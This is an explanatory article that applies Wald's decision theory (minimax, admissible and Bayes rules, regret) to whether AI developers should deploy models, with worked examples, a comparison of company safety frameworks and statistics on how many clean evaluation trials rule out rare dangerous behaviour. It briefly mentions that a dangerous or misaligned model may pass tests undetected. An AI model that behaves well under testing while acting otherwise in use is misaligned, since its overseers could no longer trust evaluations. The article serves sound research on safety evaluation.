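# Minimax and admissible decision rules for AI deployment when catastrophic losses are unbounded

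## The decision problem and the terms used to analyse it

Statistical decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose an action when its consequences depend on facts that the chooser cannot observe directly but can gather data about. The mathematician Abraham Wald founded it between 1939 and 1950. It applies to a decision that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) face with each new model. Before release, a developer runs evaluations, which are tests designed to bring out dangerous behaviour, and then chooses whether to deploy the model, hold it back or retrain it. The results are evidence about how much harm the model would do, but they are inconclusive, since a safe model may fail a test and a dangerous one may pass.

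Wald's theory offers two main tools for such a choice. Admissibility discards a plan if another does at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one. The minimax criterion ranks plans by how badly they do in the worst case. Both are easiest to use when losses are bounded, but the losses from a catastrophe caused by an AI model may have no obvious limit. Little published work applies the theory to AI deployment. An invented example with one test is enough to define its terms.

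### States, results, actions and rules

Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, built the theory from a few components that apply to the developer's problem with little change. A *state* is the unknown truth about the model and the world that determines how harmful deployment would be. The probability of each evaluation result depends on the state. After seeing the result, the developer takes an *action*: deploy, hold or retrain. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad an action is in a given state. Wald also called it a weight, and held that choosing these numbers depends on the purpose of the investigation and is not a mathematical or statistical question. In industrial production, losses are often measured in money.

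A *decision rule* is a plan, fixed before the results come in, that assigns an action to every possible result. "Deploy if the model passes, otherwise retrain" and "hold whatever the result" are both decision rules. With three actions and two possible results there are nine rules, and the number grows quickly as results become more detailed. A rule need not include a verdict on whether the model is safe. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald's rules go from data to action, and that they can do so without drawing a conclusion about the state.

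This view was broader than that of most statisticians at the time, who worked on testing hypotheses and estimating quantities. Wald gave the example of a manufacturer who has to keep a product's quality between two limits and must decide from a sample whether it is below, between or above them. This decision is neither a test of a single hypothesis nor an estimate. The choice between deploying, holding and retraining has the same form.

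A rule's expected loss in a given state is the average of the losses it would lead to after each result that state could produce, weighted by the probabilities of those results. The rule's *risk function* gives its expected loss in each state. "Risk" is narrower here than in ordinary talk about AI, because it means an average loss with the state held fixed and includes no judgement about how likely that state is.

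Wald compared whole rules in this way before any result was known. For the developer, whether it is wise to deploy models that pass an evaluation depends on how often dangerous models also pass and on what happens to safe models that fail. A single pass doesn't show either, so the developer needs the risk function, which takes into account all the results that might have occurred.

### One test and four rules

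In this example, a developer must deploy or hold a model that is either safe or dangerous, and cannot retrain it. The developer has one test, which 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones pass. Holding a safe model incurs a loss of 1, in whatever unit the developer uses for lost benefits, and deploying a dangerous one incurs a loss of 10. The correct decisions, deploying a safe model and holding a dangerous one, incur no loss.

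With two results and two actions, there are four possible rules. Under "deploy if passed", the developer holds a safe model if it fails, which happens with probability 0.1. Holding it incurs a loss of 1, so the expected loss in the safe state is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The developer deploys a dangerous model if it passes, which happens with probability 0.2. Deploying it incurs a loss of 10, so the expected loss in the dangerous state is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The same method gives the expected losses of the other three rules.

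| Rule | Expected loss if safe | Expected loss if dangerous | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deploy | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deploy if passed | 0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Deploy if failed | 0.9 | 8 | 8 |

"Deploy if failed" uses the test backwards and has a higher expected loss than "deploy if passed" in both states, so "deploy if passed" *dominates* it. One rule dominates another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. Dominated rules are called *inadmissible*, and all other rules are *admissible*.

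A developer can reject a dominated rule without judging which state is true. Wald asked readers to imagine two statisticians who apply different procedures to the same long series of samples, and to compare their records. Suppose, similarly, that two developers each judge 1,000 models, and that the first deploys after a pass and the second after a failure. If all the models are safe, the first needlessly holds back about 100 and the second about 900. If all are dangerous, the first wrongly deploys about 200 and the second about 800. Wald thought there could scarcely be any argument against choosing an admissible rule, and Manski calls respect for dominance close to universally accepted.

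However, admissibility does little to narrow the developer's choice, because the three remaining rules are all admissible. "Always deploy" is best if the model is safe, "always hold" is best if it is dangerous, and "deploy if passed" lies between them in both states. The first two are admissible even though they ignore the evidence. Choosing among the three rules requires weighing the safe state against the dangerous one, and the criteria differ in how they do this.

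### The worst case

A *minimax rule* has the lowest possible maximum expected loss across all states. Of the four rules in the table, "always hold" has the lowest maximum expected loss, at 1. A developer choosing among these four by the minimax criterion would therefore never deploy anything and would have no reason to run the test.

The developer can do better by choosing between rules at random. Suppose the developer uses "deploy if passed" with probability q and "always hold" otherwise. The expected loss is then 0.1q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q if the model is safe, and 2q if it is dangerous. Raising q lowers the expected loss in the safe state and raises it in the dangerous state, so the higher of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting 1 − 0.9q = 2q gives q = 1/2.9, or about 0.345, and an expected loss of about 0.69 in both states. The developer therefore holds any model that fails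 the test and has a 0.345 probability of deploying one that passes. Making some use of the test in this way lowers the worst-case expected loss from 1 to 0.69.

Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its expected loss in the safe state on one axis and its expected loss in the dangerous state on the other. Mixing two rules gives every point on the straight line between them. The admissible rules, mixtures included, form the lower-left edge of the shape made by all these points. *Statistical decision theory* (Kasy, 2022) compares this edge to the set of efficient allocations in economics, where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In the example, the minimax rule is the point on the edge where the two expected losses are equal.

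Minimax rules often, but not always, have the same expected loss in every state. Kasy proves that an admissible rule with this property must be minimax, because a rule with a lower worst case would have a lower expected loss in every state and so would dominate it. Wald considered the property a practical advantage because the user knows the exact risk without knowing the state.

A lottery over releases will still look odd to most people, and its guarantee is limited because 0.69 is an average taken before the draw. If the draw selects "deploy if passed", a dangerous model again has an expected loss of 2, which is higher than any loss under "always hold". A developer who objects to this can refuse to mix and accept a worst case of 1.

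### Averages over a prior

The other way to compare admissible rules is to assign probabilities to the states. A *prior* is a probability distribution over states held before the evaluation, and a *Bayes rule* minimises the expected loss averaged over states using that prior.

Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. The average loss is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for "always deploy", 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for "always hold", and 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195 for "deploy if passed". The Bayes rule for this prior is "deploy if passed", which uses no random draw.

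The best rule depends on π, the prior probability that the model is dangerous. The average losses are 10π for "always deploy", 0.1 + 1.9π for "deploy if passed" and 1 − π for "always hold". "Deploy if failed" is never best. "Always deploy" is best when π is below about 0.012, "deploy if passed" is best from there to about 0.31, and "always hold" is best above that.

The lowest average loss that the developer can achieve also changes with π. It is zero when π is 0 or 1, because a developer who knows the state can take the right action. It peaks at 0.69 when π = 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31. This value of π is the *least favourable prior*, the one at which the lowest achievable average loss is highest.

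This prior is awkward because it takes away the value of the test. Kasy notes that a Bayes rule can be found one result at a time, by choosing the action with the lowest expected loss given that result. With a prior of 0.31, a model that passes still has a 1 in 11 chance of being dangerous. Deploying it then has an expected loss of 10 × 1/11, the same as the expected loss of 1 × 10/11 from holding it. After a failure, holding is clearly better, so the developer might as well hold whatever the result.

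Wald thought it reasonable to minimise an average of this kind if a prior was available. But he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct a distribution expressing degrees of belief, so he preferred a definition of the best rule that did not require one. His doubt has some force for a new AI model, because past releases may be a poor guide. Still, minimax does not avoid priors entirely. The minimax rule in the example is also a Bayes rule for the prior of 0.31, tied with the two rules it mixes. In that respect, a developer who adopts it behaves like someone who thinks the model has nearly a one-in-three chance of being dangerous.

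### A game against nature

The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, explains why the lowest worst case and the highest of the best averages are both 0.69. It concerns games between two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states that when each player has a finite list of strategies and may choose among them at random, the highest average gain one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit the other can put on their average loss.

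To apply the theorem, we treat the developer's problem as a game against "nature". The developer picks a rule, nature picks a state, and the developer incurs the expected loss. In Lyapunov's *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry, *Statistical game*, a random choice by nature is a prior, and a random choice by the statistician, here the developer, is a randomised rule.

The order of play matters when neither side can randomise. If the developer must commit to one of the four rules before nature picks the worse state, the developer loses at least 1. If nature must reveal its state first, the developer takes the right action and loses 0. Randomising lets the developer reduce the first loss to an expected 0.69 and lets nature raise the second to the same value, so the order no longer matters.

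One can check the result without the general theorem. The mixed rule has an expected loss of 0.69 in each state, so its worst case is 0.69. Under the prior of 0.31, every rule has an average loss of at least 0.69. A rule with a worst case below 0.69 would have an average loss below 0.69 under that prior, so no such rule exists. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, notes that people usually solve such problems this way in practice, guessing a minimax rule and a matching prior from whatever clues they have and then verifying the guess.

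The minimax rule does not require assuming that nature is malevolent, because a worst-case guarantee holds whether or not anyone is trying to bring the worst case about. Wald knew that nature has no interest in harming anyone, but wrote in 1950 that, since nature's choice is unknown, it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if nature wanted to maximise the risk. Savage was firmer, and treated it as a misunderstanding to read the rule as an assumption of malevolence.

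Most of these ideas date from Abraham Wald's first years in the United States, after he emigrated from Austria in 1938 and took up statistics at Columbia University. According to MacTutor's biography *Abraham Wald*, a paper he published in 1939 defined loss and risk functions, priors, and Bayes, admissible and minimax rules. The International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) adds the least favourable prior to that list, and reports disagreement over how much the minimax idea owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper.

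In *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the period, Giocoli (2011) traces the idea of a game against nature to a paper Wald published in 1945, the year after von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. A 1947 theorem connected admissible rules with Bayes rules. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) then showed that minimax rules exist under fairly weak conditions, and a 1950 book with the same title brought the theory together.

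### Regret

The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and found a weakness in how it measured loss. In the example, the best action for each state has zero loss. Often that is not so, and then the minimax criterion can lead to strange choices.

Suppose that a dangerous model adds 3 to the developer's loss under either action, perhaps because guarding it against theft is expensive. The loss from a dangerous model is now 3 if it is held and 13 if it is deployed. The expected losses of "always hold" become 1 and 3, and those of "deploy if passed" become 0.1 and 5. "Always hold" is now the minimax rule, and mixing no longer helps, because any chance of deploying a dangerous model pushes the worst case above 3. Even if only one dangerous model in a thousand passed the test, "deploy if passed" would have an expected loss of 3.01 in the dangerous state, and "always hold" would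 still be the minimax rule. Yet the extra loss of 3 is the same under both actions, so it should not affect the choice between them.

Savage's remedy was to judge each action by its *regret*, which is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same state. A *minimax-regret rule* makes the highest expected regret over all states as low as possible. Subtracting the unavoidable loss of 3 restores the original table, the mixed rule and its worst case of 0.69. With the better test, "deploy if passed" has a highest expected regret of 0.1, against 1 for "always hold", so the better evidence affects the choice of rule. Manski describes a minimax-regret choice as uniformly nearest to the best possible.

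Giocoli explains that Savage called this difference "loss" in 1951 and only later, half-heartedly, renamed it "regret". Older texts can therefore be confusing, because what Savage called "minimax loss" is now called minimax regret. In problems where the correct action always has a loss of 0, as in the original example, loss and regret are equal, so the two criteria agree.

Savage had mixed views of the criterion from the start. He thought that a single person always has some beliefs about the states and can use them as a prior. A group whose members disagree has no common prior, but it could use the minimax rule as a compromise that departs as little as possible from anyone's opinion. This defence suits a company board or a panel of safety reviewers better than a lone statistician. By 1961, however, Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure". Others, including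 the mathematician John Milnor in *Games Against Nature* (1951), had meanwhile begun to compare the criteria by the general principles that each one satisfies or breaks.

### Bounded, unbounded and infinite losses

In the example, no action can lead to a loss greater than 10. A loss is *bounded* if, as here, one number caps it for every action in every state. Wald's general theorems assume bounded losses. If the single dangerous state were replaced by an endless list of worse and worse ones, in which deploying led to losses of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the loss would be *unbounded*, because no number would cap all of these values even though each is finite. A loss is *infinite* if its value in some single state is infinite. A developer who thought human extinction worse than any finite amount of other harm would be assigning an infinite loss to that one state.

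An unbounded quantity can have either an infinite or a finite average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes the standard example of an infinite average, a coin game that pays $2 if the first head comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Every prize is finite, but there is no largest one. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected payment, because the prize doubles as its probability halves, so the sum grows without limit. In contrast, if the possible states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the corresponding losses from deploying are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the loss is unbounded but its average is exactly 2.

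## Writing down the actions, states and losses

To use Wald's theory, a developer has to list the actions it could take, the states that might be true and the loss from each action in each state. These lists settle part of the decision in advance, because any criterion compares only the listed actions, and only by their losses in the listed states.

### Actions between deploying and holding

Developers have more options than deploying, holding and retraining. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models, covers forms of deployment ranging from internal use to trials with a limited percentage of users to open release, in which outsiders can download the model. A developer can also add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or withhold one ability while releasing the rest. For example, Fortune (2026) reported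 that OpenAI would give only a handful of partners the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities of Astra, a model unusually good at hacking.

The action "hold" also needs a definition, because a developer may still run an unreleased model internally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) warns that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause may still allow limited releases or internal use, so a developer that lists "hold" as an action should specify which of these holding rules out.

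### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made two decisions in 2026 that fall between deploying a model and holding it back. In April it had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was much better at hacking than earlier ones. This skill can be used to repair software flaws or to exploit them, so Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

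Anthropic has not published a loss table for these decisions, but invented numbers can show their structure. Suppose the model is either a minor threat, because attackers gain little from it, or a major one.

| Action | Loss if minor threat | Loss if major threat |
|---|---|---|
| General release without safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| General release with safeguards | 0.2 | 20 |
| Restricted release | 0.7 | 2 |
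| Hold | 1 | 5 |

Holding loses 5 if the threat is major because defenders get no head start before attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere. Restricted release loses less than holding in both states, so it dominates holding. A developer that had listed only unrestricted release and holding would have missed this. But if thieves were likely to steal the model from one of the selected organisations, restricted release could lose more than 5, in which case it would no longer dominate holding.

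Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the threat is major. The average loss is then 0.83 for restricted release and 2.18 for general release with safeguards, so restricting is better. If improved safeguards later cut the loss from general release under a major threat from 20 to 3, its average loss falls to 0.48 and it becomes the better choice, although the developer's view of the threat hasn't changed. A minimax developer would still restrict the model, because 2 is the lowest possible loss if the threat is major.

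### States

A state has to include every unknown fact that affects the loss. For an AI model, one such fact is the *harm rate*, p, the probability that one independent evaluation trial brings out the dangerous behaviour. Others are how severe the worst outcome would be and what rival developers are about to do. Five possible harm rates, four levels of severity and two possible actions by a rival already give 40 states.

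Evaluations mostly measure the harm rate. Repeated trials can show how often a model will carry out a simulated cyberattack, but not how much damage a real one would do. They also reveal nothing about rivals. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes some commitments that depend on its competitors, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which of the policy's scenarios applies.

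Leaving a state out treats it as impossible, and adding one can greatly change a minimax rule. In the one-test example, where deploying a dangerous model loses 10, the minimax developer deploys a passing model with probability 0.345. Adding a state in which the model passes as often as the dangerous one, but deploying it loses 1,000, lowers that probability to about 0.005. A developer with a prior could give the new state a small weight, but a minimax developer can only include it or leave it out.

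In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that developers' choices change the risk of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Wald's framework can represent this if the actions include precautions. A finished model's harm rate is a fact the developer doesn't know, but retraining produces a different model with its own harm rate.

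### Company policies as decision rules

Like the policies of Meta and Anthropic, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) link evaluation results to precautions. Each of these policies can be compared with a decision rule in Wald's sense.

| Company | Result | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model reaches "High" capability | Add safeguards before deployment | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group |
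| OpenAI | Model reaches "Critical" capability | Halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | The same |
| Google | Model reaches a "critical capability level" | Reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before external deployment | Internal governance functions |
| Meta | Model would contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Put safeguards in place and check them before deployment | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
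| Anthropic | Overall judgement in a periodic Risk Report | Proceed if benefits justify risks; delay in some situations that depend on rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

OpenAI's policy is the closest to a decision rule. OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and sets in advance the scores that suggest a dangerous capability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. A model crosses the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. After reviewing the safeguards, the group can recommend deployment, more testing or different release conditions, but OpenAI's leadership may reject the recommendation.

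OpenAI had to apply this policy to Astra in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability, so the company was acting on an inconclusive result. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the response as a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Many other tasks were still on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter security. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The written rule prescribes a halt but leaves its length open, because OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to end it.

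Google sets alert thresholds to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. It considers a model acceptable to deploy if the model is below all the critical levels. If a model is above one, Google can still deploy it after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. That judgement depends on considerations such as how well the safeguards work, and Google acknowledges that it will often be partly subjective. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations, so the list of possible results isn't fixed either. Meta's officers can approve a model, ask for more testing or demand more safeguards.

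Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has kept some commitments to delay, which depend on its rivals, and promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

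### What the policies leave out

None of these policies gives enough information to calculate a risk function. Calculating one requires a probability model, which gives the chance of each evaluation result in each state, including the chance that a dangerous model passes. Companies usually express these probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed is "very unlikely". A reader can't tell whether this means one chance in 20 or one in 10,000, and the difference could reverse the decision if the loss is large enough.

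The policies also lack an explicit loss function. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition sets a minimum but no maximum, so an accident that kills 5,000 people and one that kills everyone fall into the same category. A loss function would have to assign them different values. It would also have to put harms and benefits on one scale. Anthropic needs such a scale to compare risks and benefits but does not provide one.

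*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

The assessment found that commitments to hold were generally weak. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate the current Anthropic and Google policies. But Anthropic's rewrite weakened its commitments further by making the firm ones to delay depend on competitors.

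Some arguments favor this discretion. Anthropic considers lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and a developer that commits to a rule too early may have to ignore a danger that its tests were not designed to find. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. But nobody can work out in advance how often a developer with an unwritten rule would release a dangerous model. A developer could keep some flexibility by writing down an action for unexpected results, such as holding the model back until it has run further tests.

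### What holding costs

The most obvious loss from caution is the benefit that a delayed model would have brought. Amodei mentions medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He also expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, so a delay could allow harm that the model would have prevented. Intermediate actions also cause losses. OpenAI wrote that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", and estimated that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors.

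A rival may also release a similar model first. Amodei argues against stopping AI development partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Anthropic similarly argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument has affected the policies. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. When Google judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and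 have weak protections, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk.

Anthropic has committed to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

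The two companies therefore treat uncertainty about rivals differently. When the evidence is unclear, OpenAI has to keep its safeguards, because it may relax them only after confirming a rival's release. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads applies only when the evidence is clear, so in doubtful cases Anthropic may either proceed or pause.

Savage's point about unavoidable losses gives some support to discounting the harm that rivals will do anyway. If another company's model will cause a certain harm whatever the developer does, that harm should not affect the developer's choice. But two companies that cannot prevent each other's releases individually may be able to prevent both by acting together.

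Suppose that two developers each have a dangerous model. The first release causes a harm of 9, and a second adds 0.5. Each developer that holds its model back gives up benefits worth 1. The total loss is 2 if both hold, 10 if only one releases and 9.5 if both do. Even a developer that cares only about the total should release if it is sure that the other will, because this lowers the loss from 10 to 9.5. Two developers that each expect the other to release can therefore end up with a loss of 9.5 instead of 2. Stelling and colleagues similarly warn that companies that measure their risks against those of competitors may weaken their standards together.

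### Whose loss counts

A company's loss from a catastrophe can be far smaller than society's, because a company can't lose more than it has. Once it is bankrupt, the victims bear any further harm. Suppose a company is worth 50, holding costs the company 1 and society 1, and deploying has a 1% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Society's expected loss from deploying is 10, so it would be better off if the company held. The company's expected loss from deploying is at most 0.5, so it would do better to deploy. If the harm were 1,000,000, society's expected loss would rise to 10,000 and the company's would not change.

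A company that counts only its own loss therefore has a bounded problem, but only because other people bear the rest of the harm. Existing fines do little to close the gap between the company's loss and the total harm. Stelling and colleagues report that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own policy. OpenAI's threshold for severe economic harm is more than 100,000 times that amount.

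The loss from holding also differs between the company and society. If customers switch to an equally good rival, the company loses sales but society loses little. If holding delays a medical treatment, most of the loss falls on patients. Holding can even benefit a company's owners. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news.

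In its policy, Anthropic commits to weighing benefits and costs "from the perspective of the world at large". That is the right viewpoint for a decision with worldwide consequences, but the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer are the ones who apply it. The board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers create.

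### A running example with many trials

Let the loss to society from holding be 1 in every state, and the loss from deploying be D × p. Here p is the model's harm rate, and D is the loss from deploying a model that shows the dangerous behaviour in every trial (p = 1). Deploying a model with p = 0 therefore causes no loss.

Only the ratio between the losses matters, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every comparison unchanged. If holding would cost society $1 billion and deploying a model with p = 1 would cost $300 billion, D is 300. Deploying is better than holding if D × p is less than 1, so with D = 300 the developer should deploy only if the harm rate p is below 1 in 300.

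Treating the loss from holding a model as constant means assuming that a held model does no harm inside the company and that rivals' actions make no difference. Making the deployment loss proportional to p means assuming that a model that misbehaves twice as often in tests does twice as much harm in use. The example has only two actions because retraining would create a new model with a new harm rate.

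The evidence comes from n independent trials, in which the model shows the dangerous behaviour k times. These k cases are *failures*, and an evaluation with k = 0 is a *clean run*. The probability of exactly k failures is given by the binomial formula:

P(k failures) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For a clean run this reduces to (1 − p)^n. The formula is the probability model that the company policies lack, and it makes it possible to calculate the risk function of any rule. If a rule leads to deployment with probability A when the harm rate is p, its expected loss is A × D × p + (1 − A).

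For example, let D be 300 and suppose the developer runs ten trials and deploys only after a clean run. A model with a harm rate of 0.1 has a clean run with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Deploying this model gives a loss of 300 × 0.1 = 30, and holding it gives a loss of 1. The expected loss is therefore about 0.35 × 30 + 0.65 × 1, or 11.1, compared with 1 for always holding.

With D fixed at 300, no loss can exceed 300. But a developer doesn't know how severe the worst outcome would be. If D is also uncertain, a state is a pair (p, D), and the loss is unbounded unless there is some reason to put a ceiling on D.

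## Working out what an evaluation result says about a model

The binomial formula gives the probability of each evaluation result when the harm rate is known. A developer instead knows the result and wants to learn about the harm rate.

### Clean runs and the rule of three

If a model has harm rate p, the probability of observing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For a dangerous model, this is the probability that the evaluation fails to detect the danger.

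| Harm rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model causes no harm in n independent trials, a developer can rule out harm rates that would have made this result unlikely. Suppose the developer rules out every rate p at which the probability of seeing no harm is below 5%. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

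After 520 clean trials, the exact 95% upper bound on p is 0.57%, or one in 174. In the running example with D = 300, deploying is better than holding only if p is below 1 in 300, and the developer needs 898 clean trials to bring the bound below that. The 95% means that the method gives too low a bound at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, which would also depend on a prior.

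The rule covers one kind of failure, but a developer usually worries about many. In *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) start by extending the rule to M possible kinds of failure. The developer can then be 95% confident that every kind it has not seen has a rate below about ln(M/0.05)/n. With 1,000 kinds and 520 trials, this bound is 1.9%, compared with 0.57% for a single kind. The bound rises slowly with M but becomes useless if the number of kinds has no limit. Colombi and colleagues prove that no informative bound can be fixed before seeing the data in that case. Their alternative uses the pattern of failures that did appear.

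### Comparing a dangerous model with a safer one

A bound on the harm rate doesn't show how far a clean run should change the developer's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is safe. Kaur's main calculations give the dangerous model a harm rate of p and the safe model half that rate. The ratio for a clean run is then:

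[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of danger by this ratio gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety. With 520 trials and p = 0.001, the ratio is 0.77, so a developer that had thought the two states equally likely would lower its probability of danger only from 50% to about 44%.

For small p, the ratio is close to e^(−np/2), so if the behaviour is ten times rarer, the developer needs ten times as many trials to get the same evidence. Kaur works out how many clean trials would meet several standards.

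| Standard | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A dangerous model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that a developer could feasibly run. A clean run of that length halves the odds of danger only if p is at least about 0.000014, or one in 72,000. Below that rate, no feasible benchmark meets even this modest standard. The threshold depends on the assumed number of trials, and a developer that could run ten million would lower it by a factor of 100. Kaur does not say that any particular catastrophic behaviour is this rare, because the true rates are disputed and mostly unmeasured.

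Some of the difficulty comes from comparing p with half of p. Kaur chose this comparison because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. But two models with similarly low harm rates will both usually pass, so a pass does little to tell them apart. At p = 0.01, a hundredfold fall in the odds takes 915 clean trials. It would take 459 if the safe model never showed the behaviour, and about 4,560 if the safe model's rate were 90% of the dangerous model's. Even if the safe model never showed the behaviour, the number of trials would grow in proportion to 1/p, so rare behaviour remains hard to rule out.

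Halving the harm rate may also leave the decision unchanged. With D = 300, harm rates of 0.01 and 0.005 give deployment losses of 3 and 1.5. Holding a model gives a loss of 1, so the developer should hold both models and gains nothing by telling them apart. Telling 0.005 from 0.0025 would be useful, because the lower rate gives a deployment loss of 0.75, which is less than the loss from holding.

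### A clean run against a single failure

Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that has exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure is 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n − 1). The factor of 2 is there because a failure on any given trial is twice as likely with the dangerous model, and the remaining factor reflects the evidence of safety from the other n − 1 trials. With 520 trials and p = 0.001, the ratio is 1.54.

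To compare results that point in opposite directions, Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. In this case the single failure provides 0.625 bits and the clean run provides 0.375. They provide equal evidence at a harm rate p of about 0.00133, and the clean run provides more at higher rates. At p = 0.01, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much.

That last figure is easy to misread because it compares two results that both favour safety. A model with a harm rate of 0.01 would fail about five times in 520 trials, and one with half that rate two or three times, so a single failure is evidence for the safer model. With 520 trials, a single failure can point towards danger and still be weaker evidence than a clean run, but only when p is between about 0.0013 and 0.0027. A reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the behaviour, which a clean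 run can't rule out.

### From losses to a number of trials

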